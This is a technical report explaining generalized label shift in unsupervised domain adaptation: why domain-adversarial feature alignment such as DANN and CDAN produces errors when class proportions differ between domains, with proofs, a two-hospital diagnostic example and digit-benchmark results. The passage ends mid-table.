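# Generalized label shift: matching classes across domains in a learned feature space

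## Adapting a classifier to data without labels

Generalized label shift (GLS) is an assumption about how a classifier's training data relate to the data it later classifies. It applies to classifiers that first turn an input into a list of numbers (a feature vector) and then choose a class from those numbers. Under GLS, the feature vectors of each class have the same distribution in both sets of data, even if the raw inputs look different and the classes occur in different proportions. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed the assumption in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* for unsupervised domain adaptation, which means adapting a classifier to new data that have no labels.

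### Source, target and the missing labels

A domain is a joint distribution over inputs $X$ and classes $Y$. The labelled training data come from the source domain, and the model will be used on the target domain. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) formally defines the problem as using labelled pairs $(x, y)$ from the source and unlabelled inputs $x$ from the target to find a classifier with a low error rate on the target. The problem is called "unsupervised" because the target data have no labels, even though the source data do.

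This problem often arises in medicine. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic model has plenty of its own scans, but confirming the diagnoses costs money. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of electronic health records, where experts must be paid to read charts to establish who had a disease. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) points out that missing labels also make it difficult or impossible to assess a model's performance after deployment.

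Every method has to assume that some part of the joint distribution is the same in the source and target. If the two could differ in any way, nothing learned on the source would be guaranteed to hold on the target.

### Two ways of splitting the joint distribution

Probability theory allows two factorisations of the same joint distribution:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

The covariate shift assumption is that the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes while the probability of each class given an input, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays the same. The label shift assumption is that the class proportions, $P(Y)$, change while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(X\mid Y)$, stays the same.

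Castro and colleagues discuss a case of covariate shift in which a model learns to outline brain tumours on MRI scans from outlines that radiologists drew by eye. If the training patients are mostly old and the clinic's patients are younger, the mix of scans changes because brains of different ages look different. But a radiologist would still draw the same outline on any particular scan.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives an example of label shift. A pneumonia detector is trained on a year of chest X-rays in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, and in January it flags 5% of patients. If there is an outbreak, more people have pneumonia, but it looks the same on an X-ray. The probability of pneumonia given the same input must then change. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia but becomes much stronger evidence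 during an epidemic. So when class proportions change, the distribution of inputs within each class and the probability of each class given the input can't both stay fixed, unless the input determines the class with certainty.

Whether label shift or covariate shift is more plausible depends on how the image and the label are causally related. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image first. A biopsy result for melanoma would stay the same, because the disease produces both the result and the look of the lesion, so label shift is a reasonable starting point. If the label for the same photograph is instead a dermatologist's visual grade of "suspicious", editing the image would change it, which points towards covariate shift. Biopsy labels still pose a problem, because doctors only order a biopsy when a lesion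 already looks suspicious, and patients selected in this way are not typical of everyone with a pigmented lesion.

### A diagnostic classifier at two hospitals

The running example in this report is a classifier trained to separate healthy from diseased patients at a source hospital, where half the patients are diseased. A target hospital, where 20% of patients are diseased, then uses the classifier. At the source hospital, the classifier correctly identifies 90% of healthy patients and 80% of diseased patients.

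The class weight of a class is its share in the target divided by its share in the source:

$$w_y = \frac{P_T(Y=y)}{P_S(Y=y)}, \qquad w_{\text{healthy}} = \frac{0.8}{0.5} = 1.6, \qquad w_{\text{diseased}} = \frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.4.$$

If each healthy source patient is counted 1.6 times and each diseased one 0.4 times, 500 of each count as 800 healthy and 200 diseased patients, which matches the target's class proportions.

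The change in class proportions affects how often the classifier's alarms are correct, even if it behaves identically within each class. Among 1,000 source patients, it flags 400 diseased and 50 healthy people, so 89% of its alarms are correct. Among 1,000 target patients, it flags 160 diseased and 80 healthy people, so only 67% are correct. The target hospital cannot calculate this figure directly because it has no labels and does not know that its disease rate is 20%.

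### Two measures of distance between distributions

The theory needs a number for how far apart two distributions are. Total variation is the largest disagreement between them about the probability of any event:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac12 \sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|,$$

where the sum applies to distributions over finitely many outcomes. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. For the class proportions of the two hospitals it is $\tfrac12(|0.5-0.8| + |0.5-0.2|) = 0.30$.

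Total variation measures how well one can guess which domain a case came from. If we choose one of two domains by a fair coin flip and draw a case from it, the best possible guesser names the domain correctly with probability $(1 + d_{TV})/2$. A guesser who sees only the patient's true class does best by answering "source" for the diseased and "target" for the healthy. This is correct for 50% of source patients and 80% of target patients, or 65% on average, which agrees with the formula for $d_{TV} = 0.3$.

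The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$D_{JS}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{M(y)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is the average, over draws from $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio of the draw's probability under $P$ to its probability under $M$. With natural logarithms, $D_{JS}$ lies between 0 and $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. For the two hospitals, $M$ is 65% healthy and 35% diseased, the two Kullback-Leibler terms are 0.047 and 0.054, and $D_{JS}$ is about 0.051 (0.073 in bits). $D_{JS}$ is the less intuitive of the two measures, but it is the one adversarial training reduces.

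### Why label shift rarely holds for raw inputs

Label shift is a strong assumption for raw images. The X-rays of diseased patients at one hospital must have exactly the same distribution as those at the other, including contrast, resolution and whatever the technicians write on the film. Castro and colleagues describe a model trained on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI machine and deployed on conventional 1.5-tesla machines. The change of machine alters the images of every class, which they call acquisition shift. A disease may also affect anatomy differently in another population. The extreme case is the move from synthetic to real photographs, where Tachet des Combes and colleagues note that the two sets of inputs do not overlap at all.

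Published figures allow a rough check of how badly the assumption can fail. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). If label shift held for the raw images, the two collections would differ only in their mix of classes, and the total variation between them would be at most $0.342 - 0.012 = 0.33$. In the guessing game, a detector could then name the right hospital at most 66.5% of the time on average. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Software had extracted most of the pneumonia labels from written reports,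 with some errors, but no plausible error rate would explain such a large difference.

Large pretrained networks do not remove the problem by themselves. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports tests of ten networks for microscope images of tissue, which varied widely in how much the medical centre affected them. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses a collection of the same tissues under 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. In its test, a network's features were used to find a small image tile's counterpart under another condition among 256 candidates. Across seven networks, the success rate was 75% to 98% when the scanner changed and 56% to 83% when the stain changed. The stain comparison uses neighbouring slices of tissue, so a little of that shortfall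 reflects real differences between cells. Fine-tuning on matched tiles raised the rates to about 99% for scanner changes and 88% to 93% for stain changes. This remedy needs images of the same tissue under several conditions, but in the usual adaptation problem the only images available are from different patients at different hospitals.

Treating such a change as label shift can make matters worse. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that correcting for a change in disease rate when the images themselves have changed may drastically degrade a model's calibration, the match between its predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Assuming covariate shift instead is little help. Even if a given image would receive the same diagnosis anywhere, source data with no images like those from the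 new scanner give no guarantee about how to classify them.

Alternatively, we could compare learned features instead of raw inputs. A network could learn a representation $Z = g(X)$, a feature vector that keeps the signs of disease but removes the effects of scanner and site.

### Domain-adversarial training

The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) of Ganin and colleagues pursues this with three networks. The feature extractor $g$ computes $z = g(x)$, the classifier $h$ predicts the class from $z$, and the discriminator $d$ estimates from $z$ the probability that the case came from the source. One round of training goes as follows:

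1. Draw a batch of labelled source inputs and a batch of unlabelled target inputs, and compute features for both.
2. Apply $h$ to the source features and compare its predictions with the labels. This gives the classification loss $\mathcal{L}_C$, to which the target batch contributes nothing.
3. Apply $d$ to the features of both batches and compute the domain loss, $\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathbb{E}_S[\log d(z)] - \mathbb{E}_T[\log(1-d(z))]$, where $\mathbb{E}_S$ and $\mathbb{E}_T$ are averages over the source and target batches. The domain of every case is known, so this step needs no diagnoses.
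4. Adjust $h$ to lower $\mathcal{L}_C$ and $d$ to lower $\mathcal{L}_D$. Adjust $g$ to lower $\mathcal{L}_C$ and raise $\mathcal{L}_D$.

The whole procedure looks for a saddle point of one objective,

$$\min_{g,\,h}\ \max_{d}\ \ \mathcal{L}_C(g,h) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_D(g,d),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight fooling the discriminator has against classifying well. In code the only unusual part is a "gradient reversal layer" between $g$ and $d$. It passes features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so ordinary gradient descent trains all three networks together.

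For fixed features, the discriminator's lowest possible loss is $\log 4 - 2D_{JS}$, where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the source and target features. The discriminator reaches this loss when it outputs $d^*(z) = p_S(z)/(p_S(z)+p_T(z))$, where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the source and target densities of the features. Suppose the features encoded only the patient's true class. The best discriminator at the two hospitals would output 0.71 for a diseased patient and 0.38 for a healthy one, and its loss would be 1.285, slightly below the $\log 4 \approx 1.386$ it would get by guessing. The feature extractor pushes this loss up towards $\log 4$, which pushes the divergence towards zero. This is called marginal alignment, because the source and target features come to have the same distribution with the classes pooled.

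A theorem of Ben-David and colleagues motivated DANN. It bounds the target error by the sum of the source error, a distance between the two domains and a third term (plus allowances for finite samples). The third term is at least the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the permitted family could reach on both domains. DANN lowers the first two terms but does not control the third. This did no harm in a toy demonstration by Ganin and colleagues. The source was two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, one per class, and the target was a fresh sample rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified part of the target, while DANN classified every point correctly in both domains. The two classes were the same size in both domains.

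### Giving the discriminator the predictions as well

In *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2017) raise the concern that when features from several classes form several clusters, a discriminator that receives only the features may allow the wrong clusters to be paired. Their conditional domain-adversarial network (CDAN) keeps the same adversarial game but gives the discriminator the outer product of the classifier's prediction and the feature vector. This input contains one copy of the features per class, each multiplied by that class's predicted probability. If the prediction is 0.9 healthy and 0.1 diseased and the features are $(2, -1)$, the discriminator receives $(1.8, -0.9, 0.2, -0.1)$.

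Appending the prediction to the features would be easier, but the product gives a simple discriminator more information. Averaged over many patients, the appended version gives the mean features and the mean prediction separately. The product gives a separate block for each class if predictions are certain and correct. Long and colleagues describe these blocks as the mean features of each class, but each block is that mean multiplied by the class's share of the population, so the comparison also depends on class proportions.

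The product can get large, with 7,936 entries for 256 features and 31 classes. When it would have more than 4,096 entries, Long and colleagues replace it with a shorter vector. They multiply the features and the prediction by fixed random matrices, then multiply the two results entry by entry. A variant, CDAN+E, gives more weight to cases on which the classifier is confident.

CDAN conditions on predicted classes because the target has no true labels, and this limits what it can add. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that DANN and CDAN have the same objective if the discriminators have unlimited capacity and the same function turns features into predictions in both domains. The prediction is then a function of the features, so it gives an unlimited discriminator no extra information. Multiplying the features by the predicted probabilities also loses no information, because the probabilities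 sum to one and adding the blocks recovers the features, as in $1.8 + 0.2 = 2$ and $-0.9 - 0.1 = -1$. Any advantage of CDAN has to come from the limits of real discriminators and training, where a more convenient input may well help.

Both methods are still used. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026), for instance, applies them to sound recordings from different devices. Neither method uses class weights in its original form. At the two hospitals, each would therefore train the features of a population that is 20% diseased to match those of a population that is 50% diseased, which makes errors unavoidable however well the training goes.

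## Why matching all features together fails when class proportions change

Suppose the classifier makes no errors at the source hospital, where half of the patients are diseased. Suppose also that alignment is perfect, so the target features have the same distribution as the source features. The classifier's predictions depend only on the features, so it must also label half of the target patients diseased, although only 20% of them are. Among 1,000 target patients, it labels 500 diseased. At most 200 of these labels can be correct, so at least 300 healthy people get the wrong diagnosis.

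An error rate of 30% is the best case, in which the classifier catches all 200 diseased patients. The number of alarms is fixed at 500, so each diseased patient it misses also adds a false alarm. Even in the best case, only 40% of the alarms are correct. The imperfect classifier of the running example would do better without adaptation, provided its accuracy within each class stayed the same. It would diagnose 88% of target patients correctly, and 67% of its alarms would be correct.

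*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) proves the general rule for two classes. If the source error is zero and the two feature distributions are identical, the target error is at least $|\rho_S - \rho_T|$, where $\rho_S$ and $\rho_T$ are the shares of one of the classes in the source and target. For the two hospitals, this bound is $|0.5 - 0.2| = 0.3$. The bound is zero when the class proportions are the same in both domains, so DANN's success on the two crescents is consistent with it. The problem may also go unnoticed on benchmarks, because their makers often balance the classes on purpose, as Tachet des Combes and colleagues note.

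### Why training favours the wrong diagnoses

DANN does not merely permit these errors. Its training objective, $\mathcal{L}_C - \lambda\mathcal{L}_D$, is lower with them than without them. To see this, compare two representations that both allow perfect classification at the source hospital:

- The first encodes every patient's true diagnosis at both hospitals, so the best discriminator's loss is 1.285, as before.
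- The second does the same, except that it places 300 of the 800 healthy target patients among the diseased. Now half the patients at each hospital look diseased, the discriminator can only guess, and its loss rises to 1.386.

The classification loss is essentially zero for both representations, because it covers only source patients and all 300 wrong diagnoses are at the target. The second representation therefore has the lower total loss, by about $0.1\lambda$, however small $\lambda$ is.

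Li, Murias and colleagues (2019), in *On Target Shift in Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, describe the same conflict from the discriminator's side. In their example, the source images are 90% zeros and 10% ones, and the target images are 10% zeros and 90% ones. If the features reveal the digit perfectly, a discriminator can identify the domain with at least 90% accuracy from the digit alone. DANN pushes this accuracy toward 50%, which it can reach only by destroying information about the digit. In the two-hospital example, the corresponding accuracy is the 65% from the guessing game.

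The network needs some way to treat healthy patients at the two hospitals differently. A change of scanner, the usual reason for adapting, makes this possible. If the scans of each class had the same distribution at both hospitals, no single function of the scan could move the healthy target patients without also moving the healthy source patients. Alignment would then have to blur the two classes at both hospitals.

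### A lower bound on the joint error

Real classifiers make some errors on the source, and real alignment is never exact. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a lower bound that allows for both. Let $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ be the classifier's error rates on the source and target. Let $D^Y$ be the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the class proportions of the two domains, and $D^Z$ the divergence between their feature distributions. If $D^Y \ge D^Z$, then

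$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{D^Y} - \sqrt{D^Z}\right)^2.$$

The adaptation problem fixes $D^Y$, so training can change only $D^Z$. As alignment improves, $D^Z$ shrinks and the bound rises. At perfect alignment, the joint error is at least $D^Y/2$. Collecting more data does not lower the bound, because it depends on the distributions, not on samples from them. Zhao and colleagues also show that the bound still holds if each domain has its own feature extractor.

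The condition $D^Y \ge D^Z$ is a practical weakness. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that it is not easy to test, and a user without target labels does not know $D^Y$. This is only a problem for partial alignment, because at perfect alignment $D^Z$ is zero and the condition always holds.

### The proof

The proof uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Unlike the divergence, the distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The predicted class is $\hat Y = h(Z)$.

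1. **Predictions differ no more than features do.** Let a fair coin choose the domain, and draw one case from it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence equals the amount of information that the draw gives about the coin. The classifier computes its prediction from the features, so the prediction cannot give more information than the features did. This is the data processing inequality. It means that the distance between the source and target predictions is at most $\sqrt{D^Z}$.

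2. **A low error rate keeps the predicted proportions near the true ones.** Within one domain, each error moves one case from the count of its true class to the count of another, so the total variation between true and predicted proportions is at most the error rate $\varepsilon$. At the source hospital of the running example, 50% of patients are diseased and the classifier flags 45%, a difference of 0.05. The error rate is 0.15, because misses and false alarms partly cancel in the totals. The Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds the total variation, so the distance between true and predicted proportions is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

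3. **The triangle inequality joins these distances.** Go from the true source proportions to the predicted source proportions, then to the predicted target proportions, and finally to the true target proportions. The direct distance cannot be longer than this route:

$$\sqrt{D^Y} \;\le\; \sqrt{\varepsilon_S} + \sqrt{D^Z} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_T}.$$

4. **Algebra finishes the proof.** Subtract $\sqrt{D^Z}$ from both sides and square, which is valid because $D^Y \ge D^Z$. Since $(\sqrt a + \sqrt b)^2 \le 2(a+b)$ for any non-negative $a$ and $b$, the bound follows.

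Zhao and colleagues proved the result for two classes, assuming that each input determines its class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues extended it to any number of classes, to noisy labels and to CDAN. The counting argument in step 2 works for any number of classes. For CDAN, $D^Z$ becomes the divergence between the two domains' discriminator inputs, which are products of predictions and features. If the classifier puts all its probability on one class, only one block of the product is non-zero, and its position gives the predicted class. The prediction is therefore still a function of the discriminator's input, so step 1 holds. The same reasoning applies to any combination of network layers that determines the prediction.

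CDAN's extra input helps somewhat when the class proportions are equal, because if the classifier is perfect, fooling the discriminator then makes the features of each class match. But the proportions differ between the two hospitals. The block for "diseased" is non-zero for half of the source patients, so to fool the discriminator, CDAN must make it non-zero for half of the target patients too, which again means 300 wrong diagnoses.

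### Why the bound is far below the true error

For the two hospitals, $D^Y$ is about 0.051, so at perfect alignment the bound guarantees a joint error of at least about 2.5%, but the counting argument gave 30%.

Most of the gap comes from step 2. When the classifier predicts a disease rate of 50% and the true rate is 20%, the total variation between the two is 0.30, which equals the smallest possible error. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the same proportions is only 0.051. For similar distributions, this divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference in proportions, while the smallest possible error grows in proportion to the difference itself. The bound is therefore even looser for small shifts. If the target's disease rate were 45%, a classifier with perfect alignment and no source error would still have an error of at least 5% on the target, but the bound would be about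 0.06%.

Step 4 weakens the bound by another factor of two, because its inequality is exact only when the source and target errors are equal. With no source error, step 3 gives $\varepsilon_T \ge 0.051$. Measuring the divergence in bits raises the final figure from 0.025 to 0.037, and the proof remains valid.

Total variation also satisfies the triangle inequality and the data processing inequality, so one can repeat the first three steps with it throughout. The result is

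$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; d_{TV}^Y - d_{TV}^Z,$$

where the two terms on the right are the total variation between class proportions and between feature distributions. At perfect alignment this gives 0.30 for the two hospitals, in agreement with the count of patients. It also covers classifiers that make errors on the source: they can share the 30% between the hospitals, but they cannot reduce it.

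DANN therefore lowers the first two terms of Ben-David and colleagues' theorem but raises the third, which depends on the lowest combined error on both domains. Even if some classifier could diagnose the raw scans from both hospitals perfectly, no classifier that uses the aligned features can have a combined error below 0.3.

Zhao and colleagues write that reducing both the feature divergence and the source error "will only increase the target error". Their lower bound does not show this, because the actual error can fall while the bound rises if the error starts well above the bound. The bound can also miss failures that have nothing to do with class proportions. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the bound is zero and the joint error is 1.

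### Evidence from handwritten digits

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four adaptation tasks among three collections of digit images: the handwritten MNIST and USPS, and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. Target accuracy climbed in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, even though accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The decline was steeper when they unbalanced the source classes. In one version they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and adapted to the whole of USPS. In another they kept only zeros and ones and removed 70% of the source zeros.

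Tachet des Combes and colleagues also saw DANN's accuracy fall after a few passes through the data, on digit tasks where they kept only 30% of the source images of the digits 0 to 4. Their published results use the best test accuracy each method reached at any point in training. A hospital without target labels could not tell when to stop training, so it should expect lower accuracy from DANN than these figures.

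The decline in these curves could also come from having fewer images to learn from, so the errors on individual digits are better evidence that misplaced classes cause it. The table gives the results of Tachet des Combes and colleagues for one task, with the reduced USPS as the source and MNIST as the target, so the digits 0 to 4 have class weights above 1.

| Digit | True class weight | Correct without adaptation | Correct with DANN | DANN's most common wrong answer |
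|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19 | 92.9% | 95.8% | 6 (2.3%) |
| 1 | 1.61 | 72.5% | 70.8% | 8 (16.4%) |
| 2 | 1.96 | 93.3% | 89.8% | 7 (3.7%) |
| 3 | 2.24 | 68.5% | 63.3% | 5 (26.3%) |
| 4 | 2.16 | 97.2% | 78.2% | 9 (18.4%) |
| 5 | 0.70 | 89.0% | 91.3% | 8 (6.0%) |
| 6 | 0.64 | 69.1% | 91.7% | 5 (4.6%) |
| 7 | 0.70 | 73.5% | 94.1% | 9 (2.1%) |
| 8 | 0.78 | 64.4% | 95.2% | 5 (2.1%) |
| 9 | 0.66 | 17.6% | 92.4% | 5 (3.7%) |

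DANN raised overall accuracy from 74.5% to 86.7%, so the benefit of making the two styles of handwriting look alike outweighed the harm from the mismatch in proportions. But the gains were in the digits that were plentiful in the source. Four of the five scarce digits did worse than with no adaptation, the exception being 0, whose weight is close to 1. DANN classified many 1s, 3s and 4s as 8s, 5s and 9s, as would be expected if it had to make up for digits that the target has too few of to match the source.

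The confusion between 4 and 9 is the clearest case. Without adaptation, the network classified 38% of the 9s as 4s and only 0.4% of the 4s as 9s. With DANN, the pattern reversed, with 0.5% of the 9s classified as 4s and 18% of the 4s as 9s. Scarce training examples cannot explain this, because the network without adaptation was trained on the same few 4s and classified 97% of 4s correctly. The evidence from 3 and 5 is weaker, since the network already classified 20% of the 3s as 5s without adaptation.

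The totals moved in the same direction. With the ten digits weighted equally, the network without adaptation assigned about 43% of the target images to the digits 5 to 9, and DANN assigned about 59%. The true share is about half in the target and about 71% in the source, so DANN overshot the correct share and moved part of the way to the source's.

The Jensen-Shannon bound is also loose on this task. $D^Y$ is 0.0275, so the lower bound on the joint error is at most 1.4%. The class weights imply a total variation of about 0.21 between the class proportions, so complete alignment would force a joint error of about 21%. DANN's target error was 13%, below that level, which is consistent with alignment still being incomplete.

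### Matching the whole or matching each class

Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that under a mild condition, training cannot avoid these errors by making the features match both overall and within each class. Their Proposition 1 states that no representation can achieve both if the class proportions differ and the class-conditional feature distributions are linearly independent. Linear independence means that no weighted sum of the distributions is zero everywhere unless all the weights are zero.

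With two classes the proof takes a few lines. Let $f_H$ and $f_D$ be the feature densities of healthy and diseased patients, and suppose that each is the same at both hospitals. If the overall feature distributions also match, then

$$0.5f_H + 0.5f_D = 0.8f_H + 0.2f_D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 0.3f_D = 0.3f_H.$$

The two densities must be identical, so the features contain no information about the diagnosis. *Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift* (2021) reaches a similar contradiction by assuming that the features separate the classes completely. In that case, equal feature distributions would imply equal class proportions.

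Luo and Ren defend their condition by arguing that two classes with completely overlapping features would be impossible to tell apart. This argument is enough for two classes, but with three or more, the condition requires more than that the classes have different feature distributions. Suppose the features of a third group of patients are distributed as an even mixture of those of healthy and diseased patients. All three distributions differ, yet a target with 10 percentage points fewer healthy patients, 10 fewer diseased and 20 more of the third group would have the same overall feature distribution as the source. Such cases are unlikely to matter much in practice, because a classifier could not reliably recognise the third group anyway. Classes that do not overlap at all always satisfy the condition.

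Wu and colleagues relax the overall match by requiring only that the target density is nowhere more than $1+\beta$ times the source density, rather than equal to it. If the features encode the true diagnosis, the ratio of target to source density is 1.6 for healthy patients and 0.4 for diseased ones, so $\beta = 0.6$ allows correct classification at both hospitals. Choosing $\beta$ requires a rough idea of how much the class proportions have changed, and a larger value weakens the guarantee when the source classifier makes errors. The looser requirement also allows wrong matches.

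The alternative is to match each class separately and let the overall distributions differ, as GLS requires. This still leaves part of the shift in place. Luo and Ren state in Proposition 2 that when class proportions differ, no representation can make the joint distribution of features and classes equal in the two domains. This is because a representation changes the inputs but not the diagnoses, so 50% of source patients and 20% of target patients remain diseased.

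If the features separate the classes perfectly, one classifier can be right about every patient at both hospitals, as Luo and Ren show in a proposition. Their earlier conclusion that every representation is error-prone under label shift is therefore too strong. When the classes overlap, a borderline patient is more likely to be healthy at the target hospital because the disease is rarer there, so a classifier fitted to the source proportions will flag too many patients there as sick. Correcting this requires both a good representation and an explicit adjustment for the class proportions, such as class weights.

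## What generalized label shift assumes

Tachet des Combes and colleagues define GLS as a property of a representation. A representation $Z = g(X)$ satisfies it if

$$P_S(Z \mid Y=y) = P_T(Z \mid Y=y) \quad \text{for every class } y.$$

The definition allows a separate feature extractor for each domain. Tachet des Combes and colleagues give the example of digit outlines, which might look roughly the same in MNIST and USPS if each dataset had its own method of tracing them.

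Under GLS, a classifier that uses only $Z$ has the same accuracy on healthy patients at both hospitals, and the same is true for diseased patients. Its overall error rate can differ between the hospitals if the proportion of diseased patients differs.

By the same reasoning, every function of $Z$ satisfies GLS if $Z$ does, so the condition gets easier to satisfy as a representation discards more information.

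### Trivial solutions and the need to keep information

If $g$ is the identity map, $Z$ is the raw input and GLS is ordinary label shift. At the other extreme, a constant map gives every patient the same features. It satisfies GLS for any two domains, but a classifier that uses it must give everyone the same diagnosis. If it labels everyone healthy, it is correct for 80% of the target patients and misses every case of the disease.

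If labels are noiseless, meaning that some function $h^*$ gives the correct class of every input in both domains, then the representation $Z = h^*(X)$ satisfies GLS. This is because $Z$ is always "healthy" for a healthy patient and "diseased" for a diseased one. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call this compatibility with a perfect classifier arguably the most important property of GLS. Marginal alignment lacks this property whenever the class proportions differ between domains.

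But this argument works for any two domains with the same labelling function. When labels are noiseless, assuming that some useful representation satisfies GLS therefore excludes no such pair. Finding $h^*$ is the original problem of diagnosing the target patients, and GLS does not make it easier.

So GLS is only informative if we also require $Z$ to keep whatever predicts the class. The strict version of this requirement, called sufficiency, is that $P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid Z)$ in both domains, so the scan adds no information about the diagnosis once the features are known. *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* (He, Yang and Wang, 2022) includes sufficiency in its definition of GLS, which makes that definition narrower than the 2020 one. A hospital can test sufficiency on its labelled source data by checking whether a classifier does better with the scans than with the features,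 but it has no such test for the target.

### Earlier work on changes in both proportions and inputs

The idea of letting class proportions and inputs change together is older than GLS. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2013) distinguished three situations. In target shift, the paper's name for label shift, only the class proportions change. In conditional shift, the proportions stay fixed and the inputs within each class change. In generalized target shift, both change. The paper constrains how the inputs within a class may change.

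One of these constraints is a location-scale transformation, which *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* (2023) restates formally. Each class $y$ has an invertible matrix $W(y)$ and a vector $b(y)$ such that its source inputs, transformed to $W(y)X + b(y)$, have the same distribution as its target inputs. Label shift is the special case in which the transformation changes nothing. Since the source labels are known, one can apply the transformation for each source case's class and train on the result.

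Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, objected that many features are too noisy for this or do not match after any such transformation. They looked instead for linear combinations of the inputs whose distribution within each class is the same in both domains, which they called conditional invariant components. This is the GLS condition for a linear $g$. At the same time, they estimated the target's class proportions and reweighted the source to match. They called a transformation "trivial" if the class-conditional distributions it produces are linearly dependent, as a constant map's are. To avoid useless solutions, their training objective penalised components that lost information about the class.

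The 2020 paper extended an existing invariance condition from linear combinations to any function of the input, including a deep network, and connected it to adversarial training. Gong and colleagues had assumed that the class causes the features and analysed the error for two classes, whereas Tachet des Combes and colleagues require no causal direction and allow any number of classes. They also dropped the separate penalty for losing information, so only the classification loss on source patients discourages a constant map.

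Tachet des Combes and colleagues cite both earlier papers only in passing, and the connection is still easy to miss. For example, *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) lists GLS among methods that rely on stable class-conditional features but discusses generalized target shift under causal approaches.

GLS with sufficiency does not cover every change that the location-scale assumption allows. If a new scanner applies the same transformation to every scan, a separate extractor for the target can undo it. But suppose that a measurement averages 0 in healthy and 1 in diseased patients at the source, and 0 and 2 at the target, with the same bell-shaped spread in every group. The classes are easier to tell apart at the target, and no representation that keeps all the evidence can remove this difference. A class-specific transformation of the labelled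 source cases can reproduce it by adding 1 to the measurements of diseased patients.

### What the condition implies for raw inputs

GLS describes features, but with sufficiency it also limits how the raw data can differ. He and colleagues express this limit through the ratio of target to source probability for each combination of input and class. They say that two domains are related by factorizable joint shift (FJS) if this ratio is a function of the input times a function of the class:

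$$\frac{P_T(x,y)}{P_S(x,y)} = U(x)\,V(y).$$

Under label shift, $U(x)=1$ and $V(y)$ is the class weight $w_y$. Under covariate shift, $V(y)=1$ and $U(x)$ is the ratio of the input densities.

To see why GLS with sufficiency implies FJS, write the joint distribution in either domain as

$$P(x,y) = P(y)\,P(z\mid y)\,P(x\mid z,y) = P(y)\,P(z\mid y)\,P(x\mid z), \qquad z = g(x).$$

The second equality is sufficiency: once the features are known, the remaining details of the scan do not depend on the diagnosis. Now divide the target version by the source version. GLS makes $P(z\mid y)$ cancel, which leaves

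$$\frac{P_T(x,y)}{P_S(x,y)} = \frac{P_T(x\mid z)}{P_S(x\mid z)}\cdot w_y.$$

The first factor is the change in details irrelevant to the diagnosis, and the second is the change in class proportions. He and colleagues prove the same formula in a slightly different way.

Suppose a scan at either hospital has two parts, $X = (R, s)$. The first part, $R$, is 1 if the scan looks normal, as it does for 90% of healthy and 20% of diseased patients at both hospitals. The second part, $s$, is a style, $a$ or $b$, set by the scanner. At the source, every scan has style $a$ with probability 0.5. At the target, the probability is 0.9 for scans with $R=1$ and 0.5 for the rest. Given $R$, the style does not depend on the diagnosis.

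Label shift fails for the raw scans because the combination $R=1$, $s=a$ accounts for 45% of healthy patients' scans at the source and 81% at the target. Covariate shift fails too, because the probability of disease given $R=1$ falls from 18% to 5%. But $Z=R$ satisfies GLS and is sufficient, so the ratio must factorise. The table shows each combination as a share of all the hospital's patients.

| Scan | $U(x)$ | Healthy, source to target | Ratio | Diseased, source to target | Ratio |
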